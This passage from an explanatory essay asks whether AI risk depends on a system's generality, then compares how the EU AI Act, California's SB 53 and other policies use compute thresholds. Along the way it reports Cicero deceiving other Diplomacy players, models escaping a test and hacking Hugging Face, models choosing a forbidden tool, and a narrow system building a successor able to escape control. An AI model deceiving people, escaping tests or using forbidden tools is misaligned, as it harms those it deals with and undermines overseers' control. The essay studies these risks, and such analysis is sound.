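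The alternative also doesn't remove the incentive to build agents, and Drexler didn't claim that it did. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he takes for granted that concerns about agents are important. The same piece argues that anyone who could assemble tools into a safe general system could probably use the same methods to build an unsafe one.

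Drexler's picture also implies that assessors should examine whole systems as well as their components. Suppose a company connects ten narrow services to a program that chooses which to use, passes results between them and keeps going until it reaches a target. An assessor who examines each service separately will find ten narrow systems, none of them autonomous, even though the assembled system may be both autonomous and fairly general. General agents that operate biological design tools are an early example of such a system.

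Building a general model into a larger system can also make it less dangerous, for instance if a company connects the model only to a form that accepts "approve" or "reject". Claims about which dangers require generality are therefore clearer when they describe whole systems, including their tools and permissions, rather than models alone.

### A board game that rewards lying

In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, an AI system that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately and then all move at once. Nobody can keep winning without allies, and alliances often end in betrayal. Cicero used a planning program to predict the other players' moves and choose its own, and a language model to write messages that fitted the plan. In 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

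Meta's researchers had tried to make Cicero honest, and described it as largely honest. Peter Park and colleagues disagreed in *AI deception* (2024), after looking at records of its games. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they could go ahead.

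A system for one board game could therefore work out what another player believed and exploit it, which is one of the abilities the loss-of-control argument requires. Some of its other broken promises may have been less calculated. Cicero made a new plan every turn, so it could make a promise that matched its plan and break it when the plan changed, which harmed the other player just as much.

Yet Cicero never threatened anyone's control over it. It could mislead England because England was a player in the game, but it had no plans about Meta's engineers and no move that would affect them. The case shows that deception, one ingredient of a loss of control, can appear in a narrow system but does little by itself.

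It is also debatable how narrow Cicero was. Its language model was pretrained on internet text before it learned to negotiate from messages in tens of thousands of human games. A system without pretraining could probably have bluffed with its moves, as poker programs do, but it would have struggled to write a convincing promise in English.

### A specialised skill with general effects

AI research complicates the claim that loss of control requires breadth. A system that was good at designing and training AI models might be bad at manipulation, hacking and business, but it could build a successor that was good at all of them. The first system wouldn't have to outwit anyone, because the danger would come from what it produced in doing its job. *Superintelligence 8* gives the example of an AI system that uses strong research skills to give itself social skills.

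How quickly this might happen is disputed. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, notes that under some economic models, automated AI research could compress many years of progress into months, but it also reports significant disagreement.

The best evidence so far concerns Anthropic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Its small team studied results for released and unreleased models, examined data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It tentatively estimated that help from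 AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. If so, and if the contributions simply add up, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone would also fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make a continuing acceleration more likely.

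Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also says much of the redacted material is open to several interpretations. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

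AI development can speed up without anyone losing control of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. People at Anthropic still decide which models to train and can stop training them.

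The assessment is also only indirect evidence about narrow systems, because the AI that helped Anthropic's researchers was Claude, a general-purpose model. Research involves reading papers, writing code, choosing experiments and judging whether a result is real, so it may be less specialised than it sounds. Since about 2017, researchers have used truly narrow programs to search automatically for better neural network designs. These programs produced useful improvements but no runaway progress, which suggests that people still have to do the rest of the research when one step is automated.

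Still, the possibility weakens any rule that treats narrow systems as safe from loss of control, because a narrow system might build one broad enough to escape.

### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a philosophical objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They think the argument for existential risk rests on two claims. The first is that AI will become more intelligent than people and escape their control. The second, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a superintelligent system might have the goal of making paperclips.

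Müller and Cannon argue that the two claims are plausible only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Intelligence can be independent of goals if it is instrumental, meaning skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. But to outdo people at tasks in general, a system would need general intelligence of the human sort, which includes the ability to ask whether its goals are worth having. A system with that ability might well give up the goal of making paperclips, while one without it might never become powerful enough to escape. If Müller and Cannon are right, the two claims can't be combined to reach the conclusion.

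*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* raises similar doubts. It identifies three different ideas of intelligence in Bostrom's book, including the ability to do most human cognitive tasks and a quantity measured on a single dimension. Switching between these ideas would make it easy to assume that a high score means unlimited power.

The usual reply is that a system can reflect on a goal without giving it up. Olle Häggström defended the original argument against Müller and Cannon in roughly this way in 2021. Krakovna points out that people understand what evolution selected them for but don't adopt it as their purpose, and that they exploit the signals it gave them by eating sugar. A system could likewise understand human values perfectly and act on other ones.

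Some evidence supports the reply. In the propensity tests, a model's apparent capability was almost unrelated to how often it chose the forbidden tool. Fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o express very different values without making it noticeably more or less intelligent in ordinary conversation. These are small effects in systems far weaker than the ones Müller and Cannon have in mind, but they suggest that ability and goals can vary separately.

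It also isn't clear why a system would need to question its final goal to escape control. It would have to drop plans that weren't working, but instrumental intelligence includes that ability. Hacking, persuasion and AI research don't seem to require moral reflection either. The objection is more effective against loose uses of the word "superintelligence". Anyone who says a system will be able to overpower people should be able to name the skills it would use and explain why a merely instrumental intelligence could have them.

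### Harm that builds up

The loss-of-control argument concerns one system, or a group of systems acting together, that defeats human opposition. Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this a "decisive" risk in *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025) and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken the institutions a society depends on, until a shock the society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

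AI systems could together turn a minor emergency into a crisis without any of them being general or autonomous. Suppose that fake videos make people distrust the news, automated attacks keep power companies constantly repairing their networks, and trading programs make markets more fragile. Each problem is manageable on its own. Then a long blackout hits, people don't believe official instructions, and banks that were already in trouble fail. The blackout would look like the cause, even though it would have been a minor emergency ten years earlier.

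Narrow systems are fairly well suited to some of the component harms. A developer could train a program specifically to persuade, because examples are plentiful, success is easy to measure and human psychology changes slowly. Surveillance software could let a small group hold on to power with far fewer loyal officials than earlier dictators needed. In both cases people would supply the goals, and the software would need to be good at only one thing.

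Kasirzadeh's account describes how a catastrophe could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Banks, newspapers and power companies also adapt to new threats, and a slow build-up gives them more time than a sudden takeover would. But people might not notice the harms adding up, because different agencies deal with fraud, blackouts and propaganda, and each would see only its own part.

An accumulative risk would be very hard to detect with dangerous-capability evaluations, because they test one model or system at a time and every system could pass. Detecting it would require measuring the society around those systems, for instance how long power companies take to recover from an attack and how many people still believe a public warning.

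## How do laws and company policies use the distinction?

Lawmakers have to decide which developers must take precautions before anyone knows which models are dangerous, and they have mostly based that decision on how general a model is. In the European Union and California, the strictest safety rules for AI models apply only to general-purpose ones, and mainly to those that took a great deal of computing power to train. Two documents from 2023 also covered some narrow systems.

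### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates most AI systems by their use. A narrow program that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk because hiring is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for.

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of many different products. This definition contains no numbers, so a company can't easily tell whether it applies. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

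An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. For a typical language model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training data, a common estimate of the total is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

A model with a billion parameters reaches $10^{23}$ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission chose to measure the number of operations because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can easily estimate. It decided that a complete list of tasks wasn't feasible. It singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The draft threshold was $10^{22}$, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that its examples below $10^{23}$ were research models from non-commercial groups and didn't represent the models the Act was meant for.

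The Commission calls computing power an imperfect proxy for generality, so the range of tasks a model can do takes priority. One of its examples is a model that took $10^{24}$ operations to train and can only transcribe speech. This model passes the numerical test, since it produces text, but the Commission says it isn't general-purpose, nor are models that only write songs or sharpen images. A smaller model can still qualify if it is good at a wide range of tasks.

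Some general-purpose models also pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a large impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety or society. A narrow model can't pose a systemic risk under this definition, even if it could kill many people.

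High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has them if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. A company can contest this, but it must supply the evidence. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission considers the risk still present. That seems right, given that Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 have the same weights. The comparison with other models is harder to defend, because the Commission expects the required level to rise as models improve. A model that qualifies today might not qualify in two years, even though it could do just as much harm.

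The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Amendments made in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

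### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

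The law addresses rare disasters, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control in a way that kills more than 50 people. Its thresholds place most of the compliance work on rich companies with very large models rather than on start-ups and universities.

In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The hack was the first serious test of SB 53, but the law didn't cover it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but then asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

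Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish blames the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations for the gap, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A lower threshold might not have been enough, because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, although it has a separate category for models that deceive their developers.

California may go further. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state's governor announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards in November. New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

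### Two attempts to include narrow systems

In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in Britain. The signatories agreed that the most serious risks were at the "frontier" of AI, which they defined as highly capable general-purpose models and "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and some of the most capable systems in biotechnology are specialised. The declaration created no legal duties, so its drafters didn't have to say which narrow systems were relevant or who would check.

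President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days before the summit, required companies to tell the government about their plans, security and test results for models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was $10^{23}$, a thousand times lower.

The order didn't explain the difference, but it makes sense. A general model is trained on thousands of subjects. If 0.1% of a $10^{26}$-operation run concerned biology, that would be $10^{23}$ operations, the same as the lower threshold for biology models. This comparison is rough, since training on other subjects may also help with biology. A single threshold of $10^{26}$ would have exempted every biological model of the time.

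President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Arc Institute released Evo 2, the genome model, about a month later.

### How four systems would fare

The differences between the rules are easiest to see when you apply them to particular systems. The language model below is invented, and the transcriber is the Commission's example. Evo 2's largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, so the formula gives about $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The drug-discovery model is the one from Urbina's toxicity experiment, which presumably used far less computing power than any of the thresholds.

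| System | EU: general-purpose? | EU: systemic risk? | SB 53: frontier model? | 2023 US order (revoked) | Bletchley description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier language model, $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations | yes | presumed | no | no | yes |
| Genome model, $2 \times 10^{24}$ | probably not | no | no | yes | possibly |
| Speech transcriber, $10^{24}$ | no | no | no | no | no |
| Drug-discovery model | no | no | no | no | possibly |

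At $5 \times 10^{25}$, the language model falls between the European and American thresholds, so a developer could sell it in California without it counting as a frontier model. With four times as much computing power, it would fall under every rule in the table.

Evo 2, the genome model, is the hardest to classify. It exceeds the EU's threshold of $10^{23}$ operations but produces DNA sequences, which aren't language in the Commission's sense. One could still argue that it is general-purpose because it can perform many different biological tasks, and the *International AI Safety Report* classifies it that way. But the Act covers only models that a developer supplies as part of a commercial activity, and Arc Institute is a nonprofit that gives Evo 2 away. The American order might have raised a similar question, since it applied to "companies".

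Taken alone, the EU's numerical test flags the transcriber, which could hardly hurt anyone, and misses the drug-discovery model, which listed thousands of potentially toxic molecules. The Commission corrects the first mistake by checking whether the model is really general. That check can't correct the second, because the drug-discovery model really is narrow. The Act's rules for high-risk uses don't help either, since they cover matters such as hiring, credit and policing and don't mention the design of toxins or pathogens.

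The American order would not have covered the drug-discovery model either. The lower threshold would not have applied even to a much larger version, because the model learns from chemical structures and toxicity measurements instead of biological sequences.

### Computing power

Every threshold in these laws relies on computing power, which predicted hazardous knowledge well among the models in the 2024 *Safetywashing* study. But developers have since learned to build much more capable models with the same amount of computing power.

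In December 2026, McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. California's law uses that number as its threshold for a "frontier" model. IT之家 reports that he attributes much of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms rather than just more computing power. The training figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026). Another commenter in the same discussion, *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold. If most of a leading company's models fall below it, the law's definition no longer describes the most advanced models very well.

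Anthropic has recommended a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations since June 2026. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient. The change would help for a while, but if better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that needs $10^{26}$ operations today will need only $10^{25}$ in about two years, and the new threshold will have the same problem. The EU allows for this by letting the Commission adjust its thresholds without a new law.

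Lowering a compute threshold can't fix every problem, because the computing power used in training indicates how much a model could have learned but little about what it learned. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models each took about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations to train, but only the unfiltered one had much knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

Computing power is an even worse guide to which later changes to a model are dangerous. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This exempts thousands of small firms that fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, but it would also exempt anyone who undid the filtering of a protein model or made GPT-4o misaligned, since both changes took far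 less computing power.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has instead proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training. Each developer would agree not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss has the advantage of reflecting better algorithms as well as more computing power. But as Anthropic's chief science officer notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so it would miss skills a model gains at that stage. It also can't be used to compare different kinds of model, because predicting DNA well is a different achievement from predicting English well.

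### Training data

The biological threshold in Biden's order is based on training data. Developers know what they are training on, so the rule is easy to apply, and they can apply it before the model exists. It also covers specialised models that any test of generality would miss.

The order's test is crude, though, because it doesn't separate dangerous biological models from safer ones. A model for designing crops and a model for predicting how a virus escapes immunity may both learn mainly from biological sequences. Evo 2 would have come under the order even though its developers left certain viruses out of its training data. The developers of a version trained on those viruses would have had the same duties, although that version would be much more worrying. The word "primarily" also leaves a loophole, because a developer could add enough ordinary text to make the biological data a minority.

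A narrower rule could depend on whether the training set contains particular hazardous data, such as measurements of how mutations affect human viruses. Like data filtering, such a rule would probably work better for biology than for cyberattacks.

### Testing by domain

Companies' safety policies already treat each danger separately. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has different thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. GPT-6 Astra could therefore reach the highest level for cybersecurity without doing so for biology. Separate thresholds fit the evidence better than a single score would, because Astra's abilities grew unevenly.

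But these frameworks apply almost entirely to general-purpose models. Many grew out of commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul text defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models and systems, and left out the narrow AI that the Bletchley Declaration had mentioned six months earlier. Most of the companies that signed build chatbots or the models behind them, so they had little reason to object. Arc Institute and the university groups behind many biological design tools did not take part.

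The frameworks also have weaknesses unrelated to generality. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, because they focus on dangers chosen in advance, such as cyber attack and weapons of mass destruction. This is a particular problem for general-purpose models, whose developers can't list everything the models might be able to do. Low scores may be understandable in such a young field, and they reflect what companies have promised in writing, which can differ from what they do. Still, SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both rely on these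 documents.

Direct testing is the best evidence of what a model can do, but someone still has to decide who must test and which of the many thousands of models to examine. The test also has to suit the model. Evo 2 can't answer a written virology question, so a testing programme for biological tools would need its own tasks, such as ranking mutations in viral proteins and comparing the results with laboratory measurements.

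### Access to tools

According to the AI Act's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, danger depends on much besides generality. One recital, quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), lists a model's autonomy, its access to tools and how its developer releases it. The Commission can also consider autonomy and tools when it decides whether to designate a model below $10^{25}$ operations.

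These factors help explain harm that a description of the model alone would not, such as the harm caused by Knight Capital's software. But a developer often doesn't know what tools its customers will attach, and customers can attach new ones after an inspection. A rule about tools would therefore have to apply to the people who assemble and run systems as well as to those who train models. It would cover far more businesses, most of them doing something harmless.

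### Why keep generality in the law?

The best argument for generality is that it offers a practical way to choose which models to test. A regulator can usually tell from a short description whether a model is a chatbot or a transcriber, and before training starts, developers can estimate how much computing power it will take. The EU requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass $10^{25}$ operations, which may be months before there is anything to test. Evaluators can then concentrate domain tests on a small number of models. Testing every biological tool would be far less efficient, since the Global Risk Index found more than a thousand and rated only 13 of them Red.

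General models also reach more people. Suppose one user in ten million would try to cause mass harm. A specialised tool with 1,000 users has about a 0.01% chance of having such a user, while a chatbot with 100 million users would have about ten on average. The chatbot might therefore deserve more attention even if it helped each of them much less than the specialised tool would. Reach also matters for accidents, because a flaw in one general-purpose model can spread to all the products that other companies build on it.

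The argument from reach is weaker for tools that anyone can download, and it will get even weaker if ordinary people can use agents to run them. A single malicious user could do serious harm with a dangerous enough tool. But a law can cover general models and also set rules for specialized ones. Biden's order covered large models of any kind and set a lower threshold for biology. The lower threshold affected few developers because, even by early 2025, only a handful of biological models had passed $10^{23}$ operations. A similar rule today would cover Evo 2 but still exempt a small drug-discovery system like Urbina's.
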